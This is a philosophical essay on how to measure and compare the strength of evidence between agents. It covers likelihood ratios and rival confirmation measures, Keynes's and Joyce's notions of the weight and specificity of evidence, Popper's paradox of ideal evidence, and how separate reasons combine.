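In his main argument, Good derives the likelihood ratio from two assumptions. He first assumes that the strength of the evidence in a trial depends only on how probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty and how probable it is if the accused is innocent, because he cannot see what else could affect it. He also assumes that the final probability of guilt depends only on this strength and the initial probability. It follows that strength must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio alone.

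Good also objects to the difference measure itself. A rise from 1/2 to 3/4 and a rise from 3/4 to 1 are both differences of 1/4, but the second removes all doubt. Their likelihood ratios are 3 and infinity. Good's other example, a rise from 0.9 to 1.15, draws attention to a ceiling, though it is not a counterexample because no evidence could produce it. Doctor C, who started at 0.90, could not have gained more than 0.10 from any evidence, and the ratio of posterior to prior probability could not have exceeded 1.11.

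A defender of the difference measure can reject Good's first assumption, which comes close to stating his conclusion. If support is change in probability, it depends on the initial probability. Another, more technical objection was that Good's proof needs probabilities to vary continuously, which they don't when, say, someone draws balls from an urn of known contents. *New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures* (Crupi, Chater and Tentori, 2012) removed that difficulty with a new proof. The proof assumes two principles that the difference and the ratio also satisfy. Its only other assumption is that if two findings are independent given H and given not-H, learning one doesn't change how strongly the other supports H.

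The doctor with the liver patient illustrates this principle. Her examination had a likelihood ratio of 4. Because she had already seen the scan, the examination raised her probability from 43 to 75 per cent, so the ratio of the new probability to the old was 1.75. If she had examined the patient first, it would have raised her probability from 20 to 50 per cent, a ratio of 2.5. The difference measure also depends on the order, giving 0.32 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. Only the likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, and it seems odd that the strength of the evidence from her examination should depend on when she did it. *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (Fitelson 2001) argues that requirements on independent evidence exclude all but a very small class of measures, and favours the likelihood ratio.

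Forensic scientists have a practical reason to use the likelihood ratio to measure the strength of evidence. An expert can often say how many times more probable a fibre match is if the accused was at the scene than if he was not, but the probability that he was there also depends on evidence the expert has not seen. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues call the likelihood ratio the best measure of the value of evidence about a judicial hypothesis in *The Bayes' factor* (2021).

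### Arguments for other measures

Peter Milne defended the ratio measure, which follows from the law of likelihood. According to this law, evidence supports one hypothesis more than another exactly when the evidence is more probable if the first is true than if the second is. Defenders of the ratio measure can use this law to answer the objection about the coin. The scan is just as probable if the tumour is malignant as if the tumour is malignant and the coin landed heads, so under the law the two claims should get equal support.

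A worse problem with the ratio is that it is the same whichever proposition we treat as the evidence, as *Bayes' theorem* points out. Learning that a playing card is the seven of spades proves that it is black, while learning that it is black still leaves it very unlikely to be the seven of spades. Yet the ratio is 2 in both cases. Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, use failures of symmetry to criticise many proposed measures.

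The ratio is also awkward when two agents hold opposite beliefs. B's result multiplied the probability of disease by 20, but it only reduced the probability of the absence of disease from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81. One would expect the result to count as strongly against the absence of disease as it does for disease. The likelihood ratio meets this expectation, with values of 24.75 for disease and 1/24.75 for its absence, and so does the difference measure, with 0.19 and −0.19.

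A better rival is the relative distance measure, usually called Z. When the evidence raises the probability of H,

Z = [P(H | E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)].

This is the proportion of the remaining doubt that the evidence removed. It is 0.90 for C, 0.80 for A and 0.19 for B, the same order as their final probabilities. The argument for Z starts from the old idea that inductive logic extends deductive logic. *Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, by Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, uses this idea to choose between measures. In deductive logic, if E entails H, then not-H entails not-E. Likewise, on Z, whenever E supports H, not-H supports not-E exactly as strongly. Crupi and Tentori later proved that, given some basic assumptions, only Z and measures that always give the same rankings as Z have both this property and a matching one for refutation.

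This is a good argument if we want a measure of partial entailment. It is less helpful for comparing agents, because Z also depends on each agent's prior probability. If both agents had A's test result, A would score 0.80 and B 0.07.

James Joyce denies that we have to choose a single measure. *Confirmation*, by Hájek and Joyce, gives the example of Ellen, a randomly chosen resident of a town with 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists. Learning that she is a Baptist makes it certain that she is not a Buddhist, and so does learning that she is a Catholic, so every measure in the table gives the two facts equal support for the claim that she is not a Buddhist. Another measure subtracts the probability of the claim if the fact is false from its probability if the fact is true. If Ellen is not a Baptist, the claim's probability is only 0.2, so this measure gives "Baptist" 0.8. If she is not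 a Catholic, the probability is still 0.992, so it gives "Catholic" 0.008. Joyce considers these results compatible because the usual measures give the amount that each fact adds to the support for the claim, while the subtraction gives how much the claim's probability depends on whether the fact is true.

### Which comparison to make between two agents

To find out which agent has more reason to think a claim is true, we should compare the claim's final probability on each agent's total evidence. By this measure, belief in the disease is best supported for C, then A, then B. The likelihood ratio is the best of these measures for comparing the strength of the agents' evidence, and it ranks B first. Both rankings can be right, because B received the strongest evidence of disease but should still think the patient probably doesn't have it.

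The likelihood ratio ranks agents by how far their evidence would move a person with no initial leaning. Someone who starts at 0.50 and receives only one doctor's test result would move to 0.96 with B's result, 0.92 with C's or 0.90 with A's.

The other measures are useful for narrower questions. The difference shows how evidence changes the value of a bet. By each doctor's own credences, a ticket that pays £100 if the patient has the disease is now worth £40 more to A, £19 more to B and £9 more to C. The ratio gives a relative change in risk, which Crupi and colleagues note is a standard quantity in epidemiology.

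Even the likelihood ratio depends partly on the agent, because P(E | not-H) depends on what the agent thinks is likely if H is false. Suppose 90 per cent of malignant tumours have a certain appearance on a scan, as do 50 per cent of one benign type and 10 per cent of another. An agent who thinks the two benign types are equally common gets a likelihood ratio for malignancy of 0.9/0.3 = 3. An agent who thinks almost all benign tumours are of the first type gets about 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 from the same scan.

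Measuring incremental support also requires a baseline. If a doctor is already certain of a test result, learning it again doesn't raise the probability of any diagnosis. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. One response is to estimate what she would have believed without the result, but that doesn't settle how much else to remove from her background knowledge. Good observes that the initial probability of guilt is much smaller if we regard the accused as a random person in the world than if we already know that he lives in the village where the crime happened. If his address counts as background, the remaining evidence raises the probability of guilt by less, although the final probability is the same.

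Using the final probability avoids this choice, but that probability also depends on the agent's starting probability. C ends up higher than A mostly because C started at 0.90, since their test results were almost equally strong. If earlier tests justified that 0.90, they are part of C's total evidence and should count toward C's support. If C was simply confident from the outset, some of the 0.99 does not come from evidence, and whether that part still counts as support depends on which priors are reasonable.

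## Balance, weight and specificity of evidence

An agent's final probability for a claim reduces their total evidence to one number, and very different evidence can produce the same number. If we know that an urn holds equal numbers of blue and green balls, the probability that the next ball drawn is blue is 1/2. Many people would also say 1/2 if they knew only that each ball was blue or green. In 2005 James Joyce argued that total evidence has three dimensions (balance, weight and specificity), so one agent's evidence can be greater than another's in one dimension and less in another.

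*Balance* is how decisively the evidence points towards or away from a claim. *Weight*, as before, is the amount of relevant evidence. *Specificity* is how sharply the evidence distinguishes the claim from its alternatives.

Joyce represents an agent's opinions by a set of credence functions. Each function assigns a probability to every claim, and the set contains all the functions that the evidence does not rule out. Philosophers call such opinions *imprecise credences*. The probabilities that the functions assign to a claim reflect the balance of the evidence. With weightier evidence, these probabilities would change less in response to new information, and with more specific evidence, they are closer together. For example, the evidence is specific if every function assigns the claim a probability of 0.7, but not if the probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9.

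Weight and specificity are easy to confuse because more evidence usually narrows the range of values it allows. But when data are missing, evidence can gain weight without becoming more specific. Suppose a clerk's record of a million draws from an urn shows 40 per cent blue, 40 per cent green and 20 per cent illegible. If we have no idea why those entries are illegible, the true share of blue draws could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent. Another million draws recorded by the same clerk would add weight but leave the range as wide as before.

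### Jacob and Emily

Joyce's urn case shows how balance differs from weight. Four urns each hold three blue or green balls, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 blue balls respectively. Someone picks an urn at random, then repeatedly draws a ball, shows it and puts it back. Jacob sees five draws, all blue. Emily sees those five and fifteen more, for a total of 17 blue and 3 green.

The probability of five blue draws is 0 from the urn with no blue balls, (1/3)⁵ = 1/243 from the urn with one, (2/3)⁵ = 32/243 from the urn with two, and 1 from the urn with three. The urns were equally likely at the start, so Jacob's credences in them are now in the proportions 0 : 1 : 32 : 243, or about 0, 0.004, 0.116 and 0.880. His credence that the next ball is blue is the average of the urns' shares of blue balls, using these credences:

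0.004 × 1/3 + 0.116 × 2/3 + 0.880 × 1 ≈ 0.96.

Emily has seen both colours, so she can exclude the urn with no blue balls and the urn with three, which Jacob thought by far the most likely. Her results have probability (1/3)¹⁷ × (2/3)³ if the urn has one blue ball and (2/3)¹⁷ × (1/3)³ if it has two. The second probability is 2¹⁴, or 16,384, times the first. Emily is therefore practically certain that two of the three balls are blue, and her credence that the next ball drawn will be blue is about 0.67.

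| | Jacob | Emily |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the next ball is blue | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| The same credence after one more draw, if it is green | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Range of credences if the method of choosing the urn is unknown | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.67 |

The belief that the next ball will be blue is better supported for Jacob in terms of balance, but Emily's opinion rests on weightier evidence and is therefore more stable. One green ball would lower Jacob's credence by almost a third. It would take fourteen green balls in a row to make Emily think the urns with one and two blue balls equally likely.

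Jacob's and Emily's evidence is equally specific in the original case, because the random choice of urn gives each of them one exact credence. The last row of the table replaces that random choice with every set of starting probabilities that gives each urn at least 0.1. Jacob's credences then span a range of 0.15, while Emily's all round to 0.67, so her evidence is more specific as well as weightier.

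The ranking by balance also depends on the claim. Jacob's best guess about the urn is that all three balls are blue, which has a probability of 0.88 on his evidence. Emily's best guess, that two are blue, has a probability above 0.999 on hers. So Emily's best guess about the urn is better supported than Jacob's, even though he has better support for the claim that the next ball drawn will be blue.

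An onlooker who has both bodies of evidence should adopt Emily's credence of 0.67. Jacob has reasoned correctly, but Emily saw everything he saw, so the onlooker's total evidence is the same as hers. An onlooker should not always follow the agent with the weightier evidence, however. Suppose Ruth has seen only one draw, a green ball that Jacob missed. Her credence that the next ball is blue is 2/9, or about 0.22. Jacob has more evidence than Ruth on any natural count, but an onlooker who knows about all six draws should have a credence of 0.65, not his 0.96.

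### Keynes and the amount of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921, reprinted in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*), Keynes called weight a somewhat novel idea and was unsure how important it was. He observes that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but that either way "we have a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He concludes that relevant new evidence always increases weight. Kasser (2016), in *Two Conceptions of Weight of Evidence in Peirce's Illustrations of the Logic of Science*, traces both Keynes's weight, the gross amount of evidence, and the net amount that Good measured to an 1878 article by Peirce. Peirce compared two samples from a bag of red and black beans, one of two beans and one of a thousand, each half red. Both suggest that half the beans in the bag are red, but the larger sample makes that estimate much more reliable.

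Keynes thought we can compare the weights of two arguments only in certain cases. The clearest is when both concern the same conclusion and the evidence for one includes all the evidence for the other and more, as with Emily and Jacob. Two doctors who have run different tests usually don't fit this case, and Keynes offers no general way to say whether a scan is more evidence than a biopsy.

He also held that a claim and its denial always have the same weight, because evidence that comes close to proving one comes equally close to disproving the other, so weight cannot tell us which of the two to believe. He did not think an argument of greater weight is more likely to be right. If a claim has a probability of 2/3 on slight evidence and 3/4 on fuller evidence, each figure is correct relative to the evidence it is based on.

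Learning more relevant evidence may not always increase its weight. Keynes introduces weight as a comparison between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance. Jochen Runde takes this to mean that weight depends on how much relevant evidence we have compared with how much we lack, an interpretation Brekel defends in *A very confusing problem*. Suppose a doctor who has ruled out one of two possible causes of an illness discovers that there are twenty more. She has learned something relevant, but she now has a smaller share of the evidence she needs, so on Runde's reading the weight of her evidence may have fallen.

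### Popper's paradox of ideal evidence

In 1958 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that all theories that treat probability as a rational degree of belief fail to reflect the amount of evidence. He imagined a person who knows nothing about a certain penny and gives a probability of 1/2 to heads on some future toss. She then receives a report of a million tosses, almost exactly half of which were heads, and her probability is still 1/2. Popper inferred that, under such theories, the report is irrelevant, and ignorance and a million observations justify exactly the same degree of belief.

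Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, replies that Popper looked only at the average of the person's opinion. The report leaves that average at 1/2 but greatly narrows the distribution around it. Before the report, she might think every possible bias of the penny equally likely, from never landing heads to always landing heads. Afterwards, she is almost certain that the bias is very close to 1/2.

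The change affects how she should respond to later tosses. If she initially considered every bias equally likely, a single head before the report would raise her credence in another head from 1/2 to 2/3. After the report, one more head raises it by about one part in two million. Joyce takes this stability as the sign of weight. The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Brian Skyrms had also pointed out Popper's mistake long before.

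The statistician Leonard Savage explained another difference in a letter to Popper a month after the paradox appeared. Someone who knows the report gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, but someone with no experience of the penny should give it a higher one, because a first head would be some evidence of a bias towards heads. If she thinks every bias equally likely, two heads in a row have a probability of 1/3, and three in a row 1/4 instead of 1/8. So the report is relevant to many claims about the penny even though it leaves the probability of heads on one toss unchanged. Popper's reply did not address this, and he reprinted the paradox the next year with almost no changes.

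Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, divides the paradox into two problems. The first is whether probabilities can represent the difference between ignorance and evenly balanced evidence. Stability solves this problem. The second is how to define relevance, since on the usual definition evidence is relevant to a claim only if it changes the claim's probability.

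Under Keynes's stricter definition, evidence is irrelevant to a claim only if no part of the evidence would change the claim's probability. The record of heads alone would raise the probability of heads, so the whole report counts as relevant. Carnap showed that this definition makes almost everything relevant to everything else. For example, "There is a planet beyond Pluto" entails "There is a planet beyond Pluto or dark energy exists", which raises the probability that dark energy exists. In *Keynes's Weight of Argument and Popper's Paradox of Ideal Evidence*, O'Donnell (1992) argues that a simple addition to Keynes's definitions answers Popper. A Bayesian can also give up the usual definition and count evidence as relevant to a claim if it changes how later evidence would bear on that claim.

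### Attempts to measure weight

Stigler equates the weight of the evidence with the concentration of the final distribution. This works for the penny, but Keynes had already explained why it fails in general. In a simplified version of his example, a quantity is equally likely to be 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and new evidence rules out 6, 7 and 8. We now know more, but the standard deviation has risen from 1.4 to 2.

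Stability has similar problems. How stable a credence is depends on the kind of new information. A credence of 1/2 that a fair coin landed heads is unaffected by records of earlier tosses but changes completely when we look at the coin. A credence can also be stable without evidence. Savage noted that a person who gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, three heads 1/8 and so on has opinions about the coin that evidence cannot affect. These credences are equally stable whether the person has seen a million tosses, which would make such rigidity reasonable, or none, which would make it dogmatic.

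New evidence can also reduce stability. Suppose Emily learns that, after her twenty draws, someone replaced her urn with another of the four, again chosen at random. Her credence that the next ball is blue falls from 0.67 to 0.50, and drawing one blue ball would now raise it to 0.78. She has all her old evidence plus an important new fact, so by Keynes's principle the weight of her evidence has increased, even though her credence has become far less stable.

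Henry Kyburg proposed measuring weight by precision. In his system, called Evidential Probability, probabilities come from what a person knows about frequencies, and they are often intervals. If she knows only that between 49 and 51 per cent of tosses of a certain type of coin land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is the interval from 0.49 to 0.51. Peden defends a version of the measure on which an interval from x to y has

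weight = 1 − (y − x).

The coin gets a weight of 0.98. An unfamiliar object whose probability of landing on a given side could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.999 gets a weight of 0.011. One can also use the measure to answer Popper. A person who knows nothing about a coin starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and a weight of 0. If she concludes from 3,000 tosses that the long-run frequency of heads is between 0.47 and 0.53, the weight rises to 0.94.

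But Kyburg's measure reaches its maximum as soon as a probability is exact, however little evidence there is. If someone knows that exactly half the tosses of a type of coin land heads, further confirmation of that frequency adds no weight. Peden answers that the confirmation makes their existing evidence more reliable, which he regards as a separate matter. That answer doesn't help with Jacob and Emily. The random choice of urn gives each of them an exact probability, so both get a weight of 1, although Emily has seen four times as many draws.

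New evidence can also widen an interval. Brian Weatherson imagines a poker player who wonders whether her opponent has a straight flush. She knows from the composition of the deck that the chance is 40 in 2,598,960. She then observes the opponent's face, voice and bluffing habits, which are all relevant but may leave her unable to give an exact figure.

Teddy Seidenfeld's example has the same structure but includes numbers. Someone estimates the volume of a hollow cube in two ways, by filling it with liquid and by measuring a rod cut to the length of its edge. Suppose the liquid alone gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.03 for the claim that the volume lies in a certain range, while the rod alone gives 0.97 to 0.99. If she knows nothing about how often the claim is true when the methods disagree like this, Kyburg's rules give an interval from 0.01 to 0.99. Her second measurement reduces the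 weight of her evidence from 0.98 to 0.02.

Many theories of imprecise credence allow even evidence that seems irrelevant to widen a range, an effect called *dilation*. Suppose half the cards in a pile are red, and you have no idea what proportion have even numbers. Someone draws a card and tells you that it is red if and only if it is even. Consider one function in your set that gives "even" a probability of e and treats colour and number as independent. Its new probability for red is

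0.5e / [0.5e + 0.5(1 − e)] = e.

Since e could be anything between 0 and 1, your credence in red widens from exactly 0.5 to that whole range. Seamus Bradley has used such cases to argue against measuring weight by precision. Peden shows that the example causes no dilation in Kyburg's system, where a vague frequency for a narrower class never replaces an exact frequency that is consistent with it. The poker and cube cases still arise in his system.

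Peden accepts the falls in weight and rejects Keynes's principle that relevant evidence always adds to it. He says that "quantity of evidence" can mean the number of relevant statements or how informative the whole body of evidence is about the claim, and that Keynes meant the second. That reading is hard to reconcile with Keynes's principle. Joyce's distinction allows a simpler description of the cube, in which the second measurement added weight but made the evidence less specific. Kyburg's measure is then a reasonable measure of specificity. The example of the illegible records supports this, since with a fifth of the entries missing the measure could never rise above 0.8, even after a billion draws.

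### Should weight affect what we decide?

Even if we could measure weight, it is unclear how we should use it. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, imagines two urns of black and white balls. You have seen two draws from one urn and a million from the other, and half the draws from each were black. If your credence in black is exactly 1/2 for both, then under standard Bayesian decision theory you should be indifferent between betting on one urn and the other. Many people prefer the urn they know more about, and Hill thinks this can be reasonable.

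A single set of credence functions can explain the preference for the more familiar urn if it gives the less familiar urn a wide range of credences, say from 1/4 to 3/4, and you judge each bet by its worst case. But then you no longer have a credence of 1/2 for the less familiar urn. Hill wants to say that you have that credence for both urns, but hold it with less confidence for the less familiar one. He therefore represents opinions by several nested sets. A small set gives exact credences that you hold with little confidence, and a larger set gives ranges that you hold with more confidence. The more is at stake in a decision, the larger the set you should use. Suppose you know that at least 10 of 100 balls are black, and you have seen one black ball in two draws. You might pay no more than $1 million for a bet that wins $10 million if the next ball is black, but well over 10 cents for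 a bet that wins $1.

Some organisations already report probability and confidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has judged it "likely", meaning at least 66 per cent probable, that 1983–2012 was the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years, and it attached "medium confidence" to that judgment.

A Bayesian can reply that weight already has a use without Hill's rule. By your credences, the two bets are equally likely to win, so you lose nothing by choosing either. Weight matters if you can see more draws before betting. More draws from the familiar urn will almost certainly leave your credence at 1/2, but draws from the other may reveal that one colour is much more common. By Good's theorem, looking first does not lower your expected winnings, and here it raises them. Keynes saw this use of weight too, but could find no principle for deciding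 when to stop collecting evidence.

Courts use weight to judge whether the evidence is complete enough for a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* describes a rodeo with 1,000 spectators and 499 tickets issued. If the organiser sues one spectator for entering without paying, and offers no other evidence, the probability that he didn't pay is 0.501. That is above the 0.5 a civil claim normally has to exceed, but it seems unjust to hold him liable, perhaps because the evidence has too little weight. Some scholars would let the court draw an adverse inference against a party who withholds evidence, which changes the probability. Others would have the judge demand more evidence and rule against a party who fails to produce it. L. Jonathan Cohen proposed making weight the whole standard of proof, and measured it by how many challenges a claim survives.

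In *The Weights of Evidence* (2008), the legal scholar Dale Nance argues that weight's only proper role is to help determine whether the evidence is ripe for a decision. In a trial, he thinks the judge should settle that question, and the jury should then decide by probability or whatever other standard applies. In *Keynesian Weight and Decision Making* (2016), he traces some misunderstandings of weight to the assumption that it must be part of an overall judgment of how well the evidence warrants a belief.

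Keynes's point about denials supports Nance. If greater weight made a belief better supported, a neutral test result would improve the support for both "the tumour is malignant" and "the tumour is benign". A combined score would also let an agent make up for evidence against her belief by collecting more of it. Susan Haack disagrees. She holds that a belief's warrant depends partly on how much of the relevant evidence the believer has, so when evidence is scarce, a claim and its denial may both be unwarranted. Her view is plausible as an account of when a person may believe something outright. But the shortage affects the claim and its denial equally, so it is a reason to withhold judgment and cannot favour either side.

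If evidence must have a minimum weight before anyone decides, that minimum is hard to set. Frederick Benenson's theory of probability illustrates the problem. *Probability and arguments* (Peden 2021) explains that Benenson equated a probability with the observed frequency, whatever the size of the sample, so five blue draws out of five would make the probability of another blue ball 1. To avoid recommending certainty, Benenson said that such probabilities should guide belief only when the sample is large, but he never said how large. Nance's question of ripeness can be answered better when someone can estimate the burden of gathering further evidence and how likely that evidence is to change the decision. For example, a surgeon can order another scan if the patient is stable, but has to act on the probability she already has if the patient is bleeding.

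## Single items of evidence or all the reasons together

Balance, weight and specificity are features of an agent's total evidence on a question, but people who argue about a belief usually cite reasons one at a time. This suggests two other ways to compare agents. We could compare each agent's best reason, or add up the strengths of each agent's reasons and compare the totals. Either method can give a different result from comparing the probability of the claim on each agent's total evidence.

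Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, imagines someone who wonders what colour a bird's feathers are. She seems to remember both a nature documentary and a travel guide saying that they are white. Her friend seems to remember reading in a textbook that they are black. His memory may be a better reason than either of hers but a worse one than her two together.

Suppose the feathers must be black or white and both friends start from even odds. His memory has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of black, so his belief has a probability of 5/6, or about 0.83, on his evidence. Each of her two memories has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of white. If they are independent, their ratios multiply to 9, and her belief has a probability of 0.90 on her evidence. Her belief is then better supported, although he has the strongest single reason.

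Philosophers call the way several reasons combine to support one conclusion *accrual*, and Nair thinks any account of it faces two challenges. The first is to represent how strong a reason is. The account has to show when one person's combined reasons are strong enough to outweigh another's, not just that they are stronger together than apart. This seems to require numbers and a justification for them. The second challenge is to explain how strengths combine, since two reasons don't always support a conclusion more strongly than one.

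Nair's *How Do Reasons Accrue?* starts with the simplest rule, that the strengths of reasons always add. He imagines a bridge with a $25 toll and, on the far side, a cinema and a restaurant. Neither would be worth the toll alone, but both together might be. But if the only showing and the only sitting are at the same time, the restaurant adds nothing to the case for crossing. Similarly, a second item of evidence can strengthen the case for a belief, or it may add nothing to the first.

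### When strengths add

Let E1 and E2 be two items of evidence that bear on a claim H. The probability of having both if H is true is

P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H and E1).

The same equation holds with not-H in place of H. If we divide one by the other, the likelihood ratio of the pair comes out as the ratio of E1 times the ratio of E2 for someone who already has E1. Writing L for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio,

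L(E1 and E2) = L(E1) + L(E2 given E1), where

L(E2 given E1) = log [P(E2 | H and E1) / P(E2 | not-H and E1)].

If E2 is independent of E1 when H is true, and also when H is false, then having E1 changes neither of the probabilities in the last line. L(E2 given E1) then equals L(E2), so the strengths add. In base 2, the two memories of white feathers have strengths of about 1.6 each, which add to 3.2, while the memory of the textbook has a strength of 2.3. Nair uses this result to meet both challenges. A rational agent's credences supply the numbers, and the rule shows when we may add them.

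The ratios of two items of evidence can't always be multiplied, even if the items are independent when H is true, because they may be dependent when H is false. Suppose two blood tests each detect a disease in 90 per cent of sick people, independently. Each also gives a false positive in 30 per cent of healthy people, but always in the same people, because both tests react to the same harmless antibody. One positive result has a ratio of 3. Two positives have a probability of 0.81 in a sick person and 0.30 in a healthy one, so their ratio is 2.7, not 9. The second positive is slight evidence of health, since the tests always agree in healthy people but sometimes disagree in sick ones.

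Kearns, in *Bearing the Weight of Reasons*, holds that pieces of evidence combine their strengths if and only if they are independent. In his example, John has severe pain. This is evidence that we should give him painkillers, and so is the weaker fact that he has any pain at all, but the two facts together are no stronger evidence than the severe pain alone. The rule gives the same result. Once we know that the pain is severe, it is certain that he is in pain, whether or not he should have painkillers, so the weaker fact has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing.

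The strengths of two items of evidence add if the items are independent once we fix whether the hypothesis is true, even if they are not independent in the ordinary sense. Suppose that, in the population where one person in five is sick, two tests are each positive for 90 per cent of the sick and 30 per cent of the healthy, with no shared cause of error. A positive result on one raises the probability of a positive on the other from 0.42 to about 0.56, because it makes sickness more likely. The results are therefore not independent in the population as a whole, but their strengths add exactly because they are independent among the sick and among the healthy.

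Two items together can also be stronger evidence than the sum of their separate strengths. Suppose two blood markers are both high or both low in 90 per cent of people with a disease, but in only 10 per cent of healthy people. Each marker is high in half of all people, sick or healthy, so one high marker has a ratio of 1 and no strength. Two high markers have a probability of 0.45 in the sick and 0.05 in the healthy, a ratio of 9. If one doctor knows that the first marker is high, another knows that the second is high and a third knows both, only the third has any evidence of disease, even though the markers' separate strengths add up to zero.

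*A dilemma for reasons additivity* raises a similar objection about reasons for action. In some cases we ought to do something if at least one of two factors is present, and in others only if both are. The paper argues that a model that adds up fixed strengths can handle either kind of case, but not both. The rule for evidence avoids this problem because what an item adds can depend on what evidence the agent already has.

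### Several reports from one source

Suppose Nadia and Tom both believe that the bird is white, again starting from even odds. Nadia has read this in a museum catalogue, which has a ratio of 10. Tom has read it in three travel guides, each with a ratio of 3. Her item is stronger than any one of his. If the guides were written independently, however, Tom's ratios multiply to 27, so his belief has a probability of 0.96 and hers has 0.91. If the second and third guides were merely copied from the first, Tom's three items have a combined ratio of about 3, and his probability is only 0.75.

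Tom may not know whether they copied. Let each guide's author, when working independently, write "white" with probability 0.9 if the feathers are white and 0.3 if they are black. Let c be the chance that a later author copied the first guide. Given that the first guide has "white", each later one contributes a ratio of

[c + 0.9(1 − c)] / [c + 0.3(1 − c)].

Each later guide contributes a ratio of 3 when c is 0 and 1 when c is 1. If c is 0.5, each contributes about 1.46, and all three guides together have a ratio of about 6.4. Tom and Nadia have equally strong support when c is about 0.30. So the ranking can depend on how often travel writers copy one another, even though that has nothing to do with birds.

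If the later authors certainly copied, the rule also doesn't settle how much each guide contributes. The first guide Tom reads has a ratio of 3 and the other two have a ratio of 1, so a guide's contribution depends on whether he reads it first. His total is the same in any order.

### Two reasons for a belief that together refute it

Of Nair's examples, the one about John and Bill is the most awkward for addition. The two dislike each other and rarely attend the same party. Suppose the probability is 0.30 that only John comes to this week's party, 0.30 that only Bill comes, 0.02 that both come and 0.38 that neither comes. Let H be the claim that exactly one of them comes, which has a probability of 0.60.

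A guest who sees John arrive should raise her credence in H to 0.30/0.32, or about 0.94. Seeing only Bill would have the same effect. Each arrival has a ratio of 10, since its probability is 0.5 if exactly one man comes and 0.02/0.40 = 0.05 otherwise. Seeing both men arrive reduces the probability of H to 0, whereas adding the strengths of the two arrivals would give a ratio of 100 and raise the probability above 0.99. The condition for adding strengths fails because, if H is true, Bill cannot come once John has.

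Now suppose that one guest has seen only John arrive, while the host has seen both men arrive. The host has the guest's evidence and a second item that is just as strong on its own. If we compare only their best single reasons, the guest and the host have equal support for H. If we add up the strengths of their reasons, the host has more support. But given all his evidence, H is certainly false.

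No one now defends the view that the strengths of reasons always add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* reports a more careful version, on which only the strengths of basic reasons that do not overlap have to add up. In one of the cases that motivated this version, heat and rain are each a reason for a runner to stay at home, but together they are a weaker reason because the rain makes the heat bearable. A common reply is that neither is a basic reason, and that the basic reason is how unpleasant the run would be, which already takes both into account.

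This reply works less well for the party. John's arrival and Bill's arrival do not overlap, and neither seems to depend on some other reason for its force. If the basic reason is instead the complete list of who has come, the comparison is already between whole bodies of evidence.

Tucker's *A Holist Balance Scale* (2022), which is mainly about reasons for action, defends addition differently. Tucker points out that even physical weights do not always add, since a phone and its processor together weigh no more than the phone. He also lets the context fix each reason's strength before the strengths are added. Suppose helping Bert and helping Ernie would each have a strength of 10 alone, but have only 18 together. Each benefit then reduces the strength of the other, and the reduced strengths still add. He would use verdicts about which acts are permissible to infer the strength a reason has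 apart from any context.

Tucker regards this as ordinary scientific method. It may be a good way to explain a verdict we already have, but it is less useful for ranking two agents. In the party example, we would have to know that John's and Bill's arrivals together refute H before we could assign each arrival a strength that gives this result.

Evidence can also weaken other evidence without bearing on the claim itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone seems to see a pink elephant and then learns that her coffee contained a hallucinogen. Taken alone, the fact about the coffee has almost no bearing on whether an elephant is present, but it removes most or all of the support that the appearance gave. A second witness who has the same experience and knows nothing about the coffee has more support for believing that an elephant is there, though no single item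 of the first witness's evidence counts against that belief.

### What the strength of a reason is

The rule for combining strengths assumes that the strength of a reason to believe something is a logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In the simplest theory Nair considers, those likelihoods come from the agent's own credences. In the post *Nair on adding up reasons*, Schwarz objects that this theory faces the problem of old evidence, because people would lose their reasons by becoming certain of them.

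Schwarz would replace the agent's credences with an objective measure of how far evidence supports a claim, relative to stated background information. If a doctor's evidence is a scan, the background would be whatever else she knows. This also makes it easier to compare agents, because the same measure applies to both and only their information differs. The proposal works only if such a measure exists, which many Bayesians deny.

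Kearns and Daniel Star hold that a reason for someone to do or believe something is a fact that is evidence that she ought to. Kearns argues that this makes the strength of reasons less mysterious, because we already understand how evidence can be stronger or weaker. A common objection is that a newspaper report of a famine is evidence that one ought to give to charity, but the reason to give is the famine itself. Kearns replies that the report should count as a reason because it helps people discover what to do and justifies those who act on it, even though it does not make giving valuable.

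On Kearns and Star's theory, a scan is a reason for a doctor to believe that a patient's liver has a tumour if it is evidence that the doctor ought to believe this. Such evidence can differ from evidence that the tumour exists, as an example that Schwarz uses against Nair's theory shows. Learning that a coin is biased 60 to 40 towards heads may raise the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. On Nair's simple theory, this is a reason to believe that the coin will land heads. But hardly anyone ought to believe outright that it will, so on Kearns and Star's theory the bias seems to be little or no reason. Schwarz thinks that "reason" is too vague to favour either answer. We do not have to choose between them if we ask only how probable heads is on each agent's evidence.

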